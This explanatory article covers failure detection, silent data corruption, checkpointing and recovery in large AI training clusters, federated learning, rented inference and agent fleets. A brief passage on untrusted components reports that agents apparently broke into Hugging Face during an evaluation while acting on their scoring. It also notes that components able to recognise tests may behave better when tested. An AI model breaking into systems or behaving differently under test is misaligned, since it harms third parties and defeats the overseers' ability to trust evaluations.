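# Monitoring large numbers of AI components that cannot each be inspected

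## Why can the parts of a large AI system not be inspected one by one?

Nearly every large AI system is a distributed system, meaning a set of computers or programs that do one job together by exchanging messages over a network. The unit to monitor is the component, a part that can fail on its own, such as a chip, a whole machine, a phone, a robot or an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps). Engineers have worked since the 1960s on systems that keep running when some of their components fail, and AI developers have adopted much of that work. But the older methods assume that components fail in certain ways, and many also assume that a component's reports about itself are honest. These assumptions hold well in some AI systems and badly in others.

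### Four examples

Training a large language model takes thousands of accelerators, specialised chips (often graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of machine learning. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model and computes gradients, which show how to adjust the model's parameters to fit the data better. The chips then combine their gradients, and in the usual synchronous arrangement all of them must finish one step before any starts the next. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes machines of up to 9,216 chips, several of which can work on one model. A single company normally owns and runs all the chips used to train a model.

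Federated learning trains a model on data that never leave people's phones. A central server sends the current model to the phones. Each phone adjusts it a little using its owner's data, such as typed messages, and returns only the adjustment. The server then averages the adjustments to make the next version.

Inference means running a trained model to answer queries. A firm that rents machines for inference sends a prompt to someone else's hardware and gets text back. It has to trust the owner about what happened in between, including which model produced the text.

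The last example is a fleet of agents. A fleet is many components that one operator runs at the same time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks for thousands of new clients a day.

### What stands in the way of inspection

The most obvious obstacle is the number of parts. One chip is easy to inspect quickly, but a quick inspection proves little and a thorough one takes a lot of work. Meta (2025) points out that whether a chip computes correctly can depend on the data values, voltage, temperature and the chip's age, so there are far too many possible tests to run them all. A chip may pass for months and then start to fail. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard stress tests at ByteDance missed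 more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. That figure comes from one company, and the paper's close study covers 23 faulty GPUs, so it may not apply to other clusters, but it is still a reason not to read much into a passed test.

For AI agents, the parts to inspect are records of what the agents do. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractically expensive. They give no figure for the cost of logging, and their other evidence suggests that clever engineering can reduce such costs. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one real-time check on its models from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light test on everything and a more computationally demanding one only on what the light test flagged. The number of records is therefore an obstacle that money and better engineering can reduce.

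A larger budget does not solve the problem of closed access. A single phone's adjustment can reveal something about its owner's data, so designers often hide it, for instance with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of many contributions. The owner of a rented machine may refuse to let customers examine it. The bank in the example has the same problem with its agents, because the records of what they did are scattered among several firms that do not share them.

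Finally, there is sometimes no test that tells a right output from a wrong one. Any second chip can repeat a matrix multiplication and compare the results. But when an agent turns a client away, a reviewer needs expertise in the field to decide whether the judgement was defensible or discriminatory. In federated learning, the right adjustment depends on data that only the phone holds, so an odd adjustment may come from a broken phone or from a person with unusual habits. Rented inference can be partly checked. The customer could run the same model on the same prompt elsewhere, but that costs as much as the original service, and the two runs can differ even if both providers are honest, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

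| | Too many components | No access | No test for a right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Yes | No, one company owns the chips | No, another chip can repeat the work |
| Federated learning | Yes | Yes, for privacy | Largely, since the data stay hidden |
| Rented inference | In large deployments | Yes, the machines belong to others | Partly, since repetition is costly and inexact |
| Agent fleet | Yes | Often, records lie with several firms | Yes for judgement calls, less so for work with checkable results |

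The training run has only one of the three problems. Most of the figures below come from it because engineers have published more measurements for it than for the other systems.

### How components go wrong

Engineers distinguish between fault, error and failure, which mean much the same in everyday speech. They follow a vocabulary that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the underlying defect, such as a flaw in a circuit or a mistake in a program. An error is the wrong value or state that the defect produces when something triggers it. A failure occurs when the system "stops delivering the intended service" (*Dependability foundations*, lecture slides). Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a chain in which activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns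 the error into a failure, and the failure of one part becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it.

The chain often breaks off early, as an experiment on deliberately damaged arithmetic shows. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained small language models on one GPU and flipped chosen bits in the numbers that went into its matrix multiplications. In the first series, with a model of 60 million parameters, flips in several of the bits that set a number's magnitude worsened the model's score or filled the calculation with "not a number" values. Flips in the sign or in the finer digits made no noticeable difference to the score. All of these flips put wrong values into the arithmetic, and only some led to a failure that anyone would notice. (The experimenters injected faults much more often than real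 clusters suffer them, so the result is about what can happen and says nothing of how frequently.)

Faults also differ in how hard they are to detect. The easiest is the crash fault, in which a component stops and sends nothing more, as when a server loses power. Neighbouring components that are waiting for its messages soon detect that they have stopped.

A silent fault is worse because the component keeps running and returns wrong results without any error signal. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty machine by tracing the parameters to the server that held them. In the same run, they traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to only seven machines, and each investigation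 took from several hours to several days. The error-correcting codes that protect computer memory are little help here. As Altenbernd and colleagues explain, these codes protect stored data, but many silent faults arise during calculation.

Meta estimates that there is about one silent fault per thousand devices, which would be about 16 in a cluster of 16,000. Any such estimate deserves caution. A writer on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of a professional society of chip designers, calls measuring this rate a contradiction in terms because the faults that matter most are the ones nobody has detected.

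The most general kind of fault is the Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way at all, including sending conflicting information to different observers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger, while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. Ordinary wear can also cause a Byzantine fault. If a worn transmitter sends a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, one receiver may read a 0 and another a 1, and each can report that the other is wrong even though neither receiver is faulty. Crash faults and silent faults are special cases of Byzantine faults, so a method that handles Byzantine faults handles them too, but it usually needs more resources.

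### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose that an accelerator fails once every five years on average, or once in 43,800 hours. For a single chip that is a respectable record. If the chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the average time between failures in a group of N chips is 43,800 hours divided by N, and for 16,000 chips this gives

43,800 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 2.7 hours.

That is almost nine failures a day. The chance of a full day without a failure is about 1 in 6,400. In synchronous training, every chip waits for every other, so each of these failures can halt the whole job.

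Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. This is close to the roughly 473 that the five-year assumption predicts. The agreement is partly luck, because five years is a round number for the chips alone, while Meta's count also includes problems with network cables, host maintenance and software bugs. Meta attributes only about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. Six of the 419 came from silent data corruption, the usual industry name for the effect of silent faults.

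A training job can also be interrupted when no part is broken. *Leto* (2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures, and a separate study of 256 GPUs in which the share was 73 per cent. Because the share varies so much, a count of interruptions is a poor guide to how many chips need replacing.

Hardware and operating practice do improve. In a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours if each server held eight GPUs, a common design. The job was twice the size of the Llama 3 run but stopped only slightly more often, so the rate per chip was roughly two fifths lower. Growth in cluster size quickly cancels such gains. *MCCL* (2026) repeats the five-year assumption for the network links of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs and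 calculates that the first failure would come in less than half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Scaling up the rate from their smaller run in proportion would give one about every 50 minutes, so either failures increase faster than the number of chips or the two figures cover different events. Dividing the average time to failure of one component by the number of components therefore gives a good first estimate, though probably an optimistic one.

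### Unreliable and untrusted components

This arithmetic assumes that components fail by chance. An unreliable component, such as a worn chip, makes errors whether or not it is being tested, but an untrusted component may behave better during a test. A component is untrusted if the operator cannot take its reports about itself and its work as true, whether because an intruder has compromised it, because its owner gains by cheating, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its operator wants. The owner of a rented machine can save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. A phone's owner can send in a made-up adjustment. An agent may act on how it is scored, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

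The difference between an unreliable component and one that can recognise a test matters most when judging how much a passed test shows. ByteDance's defective GPUs passed stress tests and then failed in training because they were sensitive to particular data, not because they were evading the tests. Zheng and colleagues could expose them by replaying the same workload with the inputs that had triggered the failure. Better tests catch unreliable components like these, but a component that can recognise a test will still pass unless the operator can make the test look exactly like ordinary work.

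Duplication has a similar weakness. If one chip in a thousand is silently faulty and the faults are independent, both chips in a random pair will be faulty about once in a million pairs, and even then they will seldom produce the same wrong number. But faults in ordinary hardware are not always independent. In the Meta run on 32,000 GPUs, for example, a single firmware bug disabled a growing number of storage drives. Faults in untrusted components may not be independent at all. Two machines with the same owner can return the same false answer because the owner profits from it, and two agents built on the same model may share that model's flaws.

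The ladder of faults describes what a component does, while trust concerns what the operator may assume about why it does it, so "untrusted" is not another rung on the ladder. Methods for Byzantine faults require no assumption about motive, which makes them the natural ones to try with untrusted components. But they work only if the number of components that are bad at once stays below a limit. That is a reasonable assumption when one company buys, tests and runs every chip, but it is much harder to defend with thousands of copies of one model.

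### Detect, mask, repair

Engineers have three responses to faulty components, and large systems combine them. Detection means finding out that something has gone wrong and, if possible, where. Jouppi and colleagues describe a built-in self-test for the multiplication units in Google's Ironwood chips, which looks for newly flawed chips while the machine is in service. Masking uses redundancy, such as spare parts or repeated information, to produce the right result despite the fault. Error-correcting memory, for example, stores a few extra bits from which it can reconstruct any single bit that flips. Repair takes the bad component out of service and restores what it was doing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when a group of chips fails in Google's training system, the remaining groups carry on at around 97 per cent of normal speed while the failed one recovers.

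Detection requires a visible difference between good and bad components, which is missing when no test exists. Masking can work without identifying the faulty component, so it suits closed systems, but it relies on the redundant parts not failing together. Repair requires a suspected component to remove and a sound state to restore. A silent fault can make both unavailable. Meta warns that the effects of a corrupted gradient may take weeks or months to show, and by then the saved copies of the model may contain the damage too.

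## How does a large system notice and replace components that stop?

A crashed component cannot report its own crash, so other components have to infer it from missing messages. Each component therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. A monitoring component restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, before the next heartbeat arrives, the monitor flags the sender as possibly failed.

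### Why a timeout can be wrong

A short timeout detects crashes quickly but also flags components that are merely slow. A longer one raises fewer false alarms but wastes more time after each real crash. If 10,000 chips train a model in lockstep, waiting thirty extra seconds after a crash wastes about 83 chip-hours. A false alarm can waste far more by triggering an unnecessary recovery. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that recovery at this scale often takes more than ten minutes, and ten idle minutes for 10,000 chips come to about 1,670 chip-hours. On these figures, the longer timeout saves time overall if it prevents at least one false alarm for every twenty real crashes.

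Sending heartbeats more often helps only up to a point. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) argue that the interval between heartbeats should roughly equal the time a message takes to cross the network. Much more frequent heartbeats add traffic without speeding up detection, since no monitor can learn of a crash faster than messages travel. With a much longer interval, the wait for the next heartbeat makes up nearly all of the detection time.

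No timeout removes the problem entirely. A network is asynchronous if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take to arrive or a component to finish a step. In such a network a monitor cannot tell a dead component from a very slow one, because however long it waits, the missing heartbeat might still arrive later. Delays in data centres are usually much more predictable, but a burst of work can still delay messages beyond any limit that an engineer would have thought safe. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that in an asynchronous network no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of components will reach a common decision if even one of them may crash.

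### What a fallible detector makes possible

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), got around this result by asking how good a failure detector has to be for agreement to be possible. A failure detector is a service that lists the components it suspects of having crashed, and it may be wrong. They judge it by its completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every component that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects components that are still running. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every component, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

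Chandra and Toueg define two grades of completeness and four of accuracy. In the weakest combination, after some point in time, each crashed component must be permanently suspected by at least one working component, and there must be at least one working component that no other working component suspects. The detector may wrongly suspect all the other working components forever. This is still enough for reaching agreement, provided that more than half of the components never crash. A companion paper showed that no weaker detector is enough.

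One of their methods shows why such a poor detector is enough. The components take turns as coordinator. The coordinator collects the current preferences of a majority, picks the most recently updated one and proposes it to every component. Each component waits for the proposal and accepts it when it arrives, but if its detector suspects the coordinator first, it refuses and moves on to the next round. Once a majority has accepted a value, that value is final. Any two majorities share at least one component, so a later coordinator always receives any value that an earlier one may have settled. A false suspicion therefore only wastes a round, and eventually a coordinator that no component suspects gets its turn.

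If the detector performs worse than specified, the components may never reach a decision, but they will not reach contradictory ones. In computer science terms, the system loses liveness (the guarantee that something useful eventually happens) but keeps safety (the guarantee that nothing wrong ever happens). This suits most operators, because a stalled system is easier to repair than one whose parts have acted on different decisions.

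Real detectors approximate the required accuracy by lengthening a component's timeout each time they wrongly suspect it has stopped. The monitor discovers the mistake when a heartbeat arrives from the suspected component, and it then clears the suspicion. In a truly asynchronous network these mistakes could continue forever, but in practice they only have to stop for long enough for the system to finish its current task.

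Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, took a blunter approach and forced any suspected component to crash, so that the detector's report of a failure became true. Systems that manage training clusters do much the same when they expel a suspected machine and block its address. They lose some healthy machines, but the rest of the system no longer has to deal with a component that may or may not return.

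### Phi accrual: suspicion as a number

An ordinary detector answers yes or no, so every program that relies on it has to accept the same timeout. The detector of Hayashibara and colleagues instead reports a suspicion level, φ (phi), which climbs for as long as no heartbeat arrives. The monitor keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution and works out how likely a gap longer than the present silence would be. The suspicion level is then

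φ = −log₁₀(probability that the next heartbeat arrives later than now).

Suppose the gaps between heartbeats average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20. After 126 milliseconds of silence, one heartbeat in ten would still be on its way, and φ is 1. After 147 milliseconds, one in a hundred would be, and φ is 2. At 162 milliseconds, φ reaches 3. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation doubles, φ reaches 3 only after 224 milliseconds. The detector therefore waits longer when heartbeats become less regular, without anyone having to reset it.

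Different programs can act on the same φ at different levels. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low threshold, the master stops sending new jobs to the silent worker, which does almost no harm if the alarm is false. At a moderate threshold, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others. It removes the worker from its list and releases the worker's resources only at a high threshold.

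The test of the detector ran for a week on an ordinary internet connection, with a computer in Switzerland sending about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion of failure was mistaken. About 0.4 per cent of the roughly 5.8 million heartbeats never arrived. They were lost in 814 bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes. The detector performed about as well as the best existing detector that adapts its timeout.

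The test also suggests that operators should not take the probabilities behind φ literally. A threshold of 8 should produce one mistake in a hundred million heartbeats, so probably none in the whole week. Yet mistakes fell considerably as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because only then did the detector begin to tolerate the loss of a single heartbeat. A lost message roughly doubles the gap, and under a normal distribution such a gap is nearly impossible. Operators should therefore choose the threshold by measuring mistakes on the actual network. The method has lasted well despite this limitation. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* and Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* document versions of it in two widely used packages for building distributed software.

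### SWIM: sharing the work of detection

If all these heartbeats go to one server, that server can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, nothing monitors the components. If every component instead sends heartbeats to every other, a group of n components produces n(n − 1) messages per round, roughly the square of the group's size. *SWIM*, by Das, Gupta and Motivala, avoids both problems by having the components check each other at random.

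In each round, every component picks another one and sends it a short query, called a ping. Rounds lasted two seconds in the tests. A healthy component answers with an acknowledgement. If none arrives in time, the sender asks k randomly chosen helpers to ping the same target and pass on any answer. These indirect pings can reach a healthy target when the network path between it and the sender is congested.

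When the helpers get no answer either, the sender marks the target as suspected and spreads the suspicion by gossip, meaning that each component passes the news to whichever components it contacts. The pings and acknowledgements carry the news, so it needs no extra messages, and the time it takes to reach every component grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

A suspected component that is still running will soon receive the message that it is suspected and can send out a denial. To keep old suspicions from overriding newer denials, each component has an incarnation number that only it can raise, and a denial with a higher number cancels the earlier suspicion. If no denial arrives before a further timeout, the other components declare the suspected one dead and delete it from their lists.

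With no failures, each component sends on average one ping and one acknowledgement per round, whatever the size of the group.

| Components | Messages per round, all-to-all heartbeats | Messages per round, SWIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 20,000 |

Detection does not slow down in larger groups either. In a large group, the chance that no other component pings a given one in a particular round is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. A crashed component therefore receives its first unanswered ping after 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.6 rounds on average. Das and colleagues measured both quantities on up to about 55 computers, and the results matched the theory.

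The suspicion step matters most on a bad network. In one test, 17 components tried to form a group while the experimenters discarded 10 per cent of all messages. The group settled at 12 members with the suspicion step, but only 2 or 4 without it, depending on how the components shared information. Even the best version left out five healthy components, though few data centres lose anywhere near 10 per cent of their messages.

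Overload is a more common problem in practice. Some customers of the software company HashiCorp run SWIM in groups of more than 6,000 members. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) gave a few machines in a group of 100 far more computation than they could handle. Four overloaded machines were enough to cause hundreds of false alarms in which one healthy machine reported another healthy machine as dead. An overloaded machine reads its messages late, so it misses both the replies to its pings and the messages from suspected machines saying they are still running. It then reports those machines as dead, and the rest of the group accepts the report.

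The remedy is to have each component account for the chance that the fault may be its own. It keeps a score that rises when its pings go unanswered or when it has to correct a report that it has failed, and falls with every successful ping. A high score lengthens its timeouts, up to nine times their normal length. When a component suspects that another has failed, it also starts with a long timeout, which shortens as other members independently report the same suspicion. With these changes, healthy machines did not raise false alarms about each other until 32 of the 100 machines were overloaded.

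An operator who owns all the machines may not need random checking. Wan and colleagues use heartbeats to a central controller for jobs on about 1,200 machines, which is a manageable number for one service. Random checking is worth its extra complexity when groups are larger, change often or have no natural centre. All these detectors assume that messages are true, so none would stop a component that faked its heartbeats or falsely reported that its neighbours had failed.

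### Counting a fleet without a centre

Gossip can also supply the system-wide figures that operators want, such as how many components are running or how busy they are on average. *Gossip-based Aggregation in Large Dynamic Networks* (Jelasity, Montresor and Babaoglu, 2005) treats providing these figures as a basic service that every component should be able to consult locally.

The usual method is repeated averaging. Each component holds a number, contacts a partner, and both replace their numbers with the average of the two. The group's total never changes, so all the numbers drift towards the group's average. To count the members, one component starts with 1 and all others with 0. For example, in a group of four components, A to D, A starts with 1. After A and B average, they hold 0.5 each. A then averages with C, and B with D, so all four hold 0.25. Each can then divide 1 by 0.25 to get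 the group's size, 4. To count idle components, each component starts with 1 if it is idle and 0 if it is busy, then multiplies the resulting average by the group's size.

According to Babaoglu's lecture slides *Aggregation*, the variance among the estimates is expected to fall exponentially from round to round if components choose partners at random from the whole group. The estimates may converge much more slowly when components can reach only their neighbours in a fixed network.

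Averaging gives the right count only if the sum stays constant. If A crashes after its first exchange, its 0.5 is lost. The other three are left with a sum of 0.5, settle on one sixth each and estimate that the group has six members, twice the true number. A lost message causes a similar error if only one of the two partners updates its number. *Fault-Tolerant Aggregation for Dynamic Networks*, by Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, proposes a variant that is immune to message loss and adapts it to groups whose membership changes. Simple averaging is good for a rough view of a fairly stable fleet, but it can mislead when many components are failing at once, which is when an operator most wants a reliable count.

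### Components that answer but do their work badly

A machine can answer every ping and still be useless, because the small program that answers may keep running normally after the accelerator beside it has overheated and become very slow. Engineers call this grey failure. It is especially troublesome in synchronous training, where all the machines slow down together and show the same symptoms.

Wan and colleagues counted the incidents in all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months. Hangs, in which a job stops making progress without an error message, made up 9.9 per cent of incidents, and unexplained slowdowns made up 0.8 per cent. A hung job writes nothing to its logs until the communication software times out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers once spent more than an hour and a half tracing one hang by hand.

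ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, detects problems by monitoring the job's activity. If network traffic between the machines drops to zero for ten minutes, or the chips' arithmetic units are unusually idle, it records which function each process is executing. In a healthy job, most processes are at the same point. ByteRobust groups identical records, treats the largest groups as healthy and looks for what the outliers have in common. In one example with 16 machines, 12 had moved on to the next phase and four were stuck at various points. The four belonged to the same pipeline, a set of machines that each hold some layers of the model and pass results along, so the system removed all four. If a job is slow but still moving, ByteRobust repeats the comparison every ten seconds and, after five rounds, removes the group of machines that has produced the most outliers.

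This method deliberately removes healthy machines too. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline occupied eight machines, of which usually only one or two were faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss because leaving a job of this size idle while someone finds the exact fault is expensive. In one case the system removed six machines at once, and several days of stress tests later showed that two of them had defective processor cores. The comparison works only if most machines are healthy and their records are accurate.

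### Restarting from a checkpoint

Once the system identifies a component that may have failed, it can restart or replace it. A restart is enough for a temporary fault, such as a network link that briefly drops out, but a damaged chip needs to be replaced. In either case, a training job needs a sound state to resume from, so it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else required to continue. After a failure, all machines roll back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

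How often to save is a question of balancing two costs. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, which happens once in every M, so the share lost this way is T/(2M). The total,

C/T + T/(2M),

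is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM).

John Young published this formula in 1974. Under the five-year assumption used earlier, a cluster of 16,000 chips fails every 164 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 164) ≈ 18 minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work use up 11 per cent of the time. Saving every five minutes would use up about 21 per cent, and saving once an hour about 20 per cent.

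The formula assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, and that M is much longer than C. It also leaves out the time needed to detect a failure and restart, which no choice of T can reduce. It works less well for larger clusters. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues expect, the best interval is six minutes and the loss rises to a third, not counting restarts. At that scale, choosing the interval well no longer helps much, and engineers have to make saving faster.

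ByteRobust copies the training state into the main memory of the same machine and of another one while the chips run the next step. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.04 seconds or less. For a delay of 0.04 seconds per save and a mean time between failures of 164 minutes, Young's formula gives an interval of about 28 seconds between saves. ByteRobust saves after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. It keeps the second copy on a machine that shares no group with the first, because removing a whole pipeline could otherwise destroy both copies.

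### Automatic recovery at ByteDance

In the early 2000s IBM promoted autonomic computing, in which large systems manage themselves according to goals that people set. Its basic pattern is a loop of four steps, usually abbreviated as MAPE. The system monitors its components, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it. The steps share a store of knowledge about the system, such as which machines depend on each other.

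ByteRobust can be read as a loop of this kind. It checks the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the operating system every 2. Without these checks, most such faults would go unnoticed until a timeout of about ten minutes. Some symptoms, such as a missing GPU, point clearly to one machine, and the system removes that machine at once. For other symptoms, it stops the job and runs tests. If the tests find nothing, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the engineers' code. If that fails too, it replays part of the job on different groups of machines to find one that computes wrongly.

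The simpler responses resolve most failures. In the 19 large jobs mentioned earlier, a plain restart fixed more than a fifth of the failures, immediate removal another 32.5 per cent, and a return to older code 9.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent needed the replay.

To replace machines quickly, ByteRobust keeps a few spares switched on and tested. It estimates from past failure rates how many machines might fail at once, assuming that they fail independently, and keeps enough spares for 99 per cent of cases, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. The assumption does not hold when a network switch fails, which can take out 32 machines together, and the job then has to wait for new ones. Changing the code in place has also made ordinary software updates faster, taking 65 seconds at this scale compared with 768 for putting the whole job back in the queue.

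ByteRobust handled 175 incidents during a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs. It handled 128 by removing machines after an explicit error, and another 20 were planned changes to code or data. Up to 97 per cent of the elapsed time was productive. At that rate, a 90-day job still loses about 65 hours, or about 22 minutes per incident. A second run, of a more complicated model, had somewhat less productive time because its engineers changed the code more often.

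The company reported these figures for its own system, and nobody ran the same job without that system for comparison. The percentage measures only whether the job was making progress, so a job counts as productive even if it is running slowly or training on corrupted numbers without anyone noticing. Corrupted numbers remained the hardest fault to deal with. When invalid numbers appeared in the calculation, getting from locating the fault to a successful restart took 71 minutes on average, compared with 93 seconds for an ordinary GPU software error.

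### Borrowed methods for agents

Agents that work through long tasks also need checkpoints. AWS's guide for its cloud customers, *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, advises dividing each task into stages, storing the output of each stage and checking it before the next one begins. For the bank described earlier, one stage might verify a client's identity and the next might fetch the credit history. If the credit service fails, the agent can resume from the verified identity instead of starting again.

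The guide also recommends classifying a failure before responding to it. An agent should retry after a temporary error, such as a busy service. For a persistent error, it should use a fallback, such as a stored answer or a different tool. Only errors that neither retries nor fallbacks resolve should go to a person. Retrying after every error wastes time when a retry can't help, such as when a requested file does not exist.

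This is sensible advice, but AWS offers no measurements of how well it works, and the analogy with training has limits. A training job that returns to a checkpoint undoes everything that happened since. An agent that has already sent an email or moved money cannot undo that by going back a stage, and repeating the stage may send the email or move the money again. A language model may also give a different answer on the second attempt. A successful retry therefore shows that the stage finished, but someone still has to check the quality of the result.

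### How repair can spread the damage

Automatic repair uses the same network, storage and spare capacity as the work it is meant to restore. When a service slows down under load, callers that time out and retry add to that load. If a request passes through three layers of software and each makes up to four attempts, one user request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests at the bottom layer. Retries at fixed intervals make this worse, because callers that failed at the same time also retry at the same time.

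AWS recommends three precautions against such retry storms. Callers should double their waiting time after every failure, add a random amount to it so that they don't all retry at once, and limit their total retries to a fixed "retry budget". If the budget is a tenth of normal traffic, for instance, retries can add no more than that to the load, however badly the service is doing.

Restarts and replacements can set off the same kind of spiral. Suppose 100 machines share their work equally and run at 80 per cent of capacity. If a detector wrongly removes 10 of them, the other 90 run at 89 per cent. After 20 removals the remaining 80 have no spare capacity, so they answer more slowly, and the detector begins to mark them as suspect too. Dadgar and colleagues describe a milder form that they call flapping, in which a healthy but slow machine is repeatedly marked dead and then alive again. Each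 change can trigger the copying of data or the start of a replacement, which adds to the load on the other machines. Restarting many machines at once is also risky because they may all load their saved state from the same storage.

The usual defence against unnecessary repairs is to make repair slower and more limited than it could be. ByteRobust waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, before it removes a machine over a network problem, because many of these problems clear up on their own. An operator can also cap how many machines the system may remove in an hour without a person's approval. This cap delays recovery from a real disaster, but when a detector suddenly flags a fifth of the fleet, the fault may well lie in the detector or the network. Diagnostic tools can also cause faults. ByteDance's engineers once traced an unexplained slowdown to a test program that had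 removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, after which the chips ran more slowly.

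## How are wrong data caught and corrected on the spot?

A chip that computes wrong numbers can still answer every ping on time. To catch it, an operator has to check the data against something else, such as a stored sum, a second computation or a neighbour's reading of the same temperature. Most of the methods below are local checks, tests that a component or its immediate neighbours can run using only nearby data.

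### Data in storage and in transit

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a block of data and stores or sends with it. Any program that later reads the block recomputes the value and checks that it matches. For a block with the numbers 7, 12 and 5, the checksum could be their sum, 24. If the 12 turns into a 13, the sum no longer matches. It still matches if the 7 and the 12 swap places, so better checksums also depend on the order of the numbers. Multiplying each number by its position gives 1 × 7 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 46 for the original block and 41 for the swapped one. Every checksum misses some errors, because it is shorter than the data and many different blocks share a value. A good 32-bit checksum misses a random change about once in four billion cases.

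Correcting an error takes more information than detecting it, either a second copy or an error-correcting code. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the usual codes for computer memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but may miss three or more. It therefore helps to repair the first flip before a second one hits the same place. Background scrubbing does this by regularly reading through memory or disks, checking every block and rewriting the damaged ones. The chance that two flips hit the same block between passes grows with the square of the time between passes. Scrubbing twice as often cuts that chance to about a quarter, but there are twice as many intervals in a year, so the yearly risk roughly halves.

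Scrubbing only finds data that changed after the program computed the checksum. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a similar gap in a network at MIT. The network checked every packet on each hop from one computer to the next, but one of these computers swapped two bytes about once per million while copying data internally. The checksums covered only the hops, so damaged source files of an operating system got through, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts. The paper argues that only a check at the two ends, here the sender's file and the receiver's, can show that the whole transfer worked. Checks along the way can save time by catching errors early, but they do not replace the end-to-end check.

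The same gap exists in training. Large jobs usually run several replicas, groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model. Comparing checksums of the copies catches a replica whose stored parameters have changed. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this check misses an error in computing a gradient. When the replicas average their gradients, the error spreads to all of them, so they hold the same wrong parameters and their checksums agree.

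### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplications make up most of the work in training a language model, and they have a structure that makes checking cheap. Huang and Abraham used it in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). Suppose a chip has to multiply

A = (1 2; 3 4) by B = (5 6; 7 8),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The method adds a third row to A with the sums of its columns, (4 6), and a third column to B with the sums of its rows, 11 and 15. The chip then multiplies the enlarged matrices in the ordinary way and gets this result:

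| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum row | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The checksums of the inputs have become checksums of the product, since 19 + 22 = 41, 19 + 43 = 62 and so on. Suppose a fault changes the 43 to 47. The second row then adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the first column to 66 instead of 62. The wrong number must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting the excess of 4 corrects it. This works for a single wrong number, but several may be detectable without being correctable. For matrices with n rows and columns, the checksums raise the number of multiplications from n³ to n³ + 2n² + n, an increase of only 0.05 per cent for n = 4,096.

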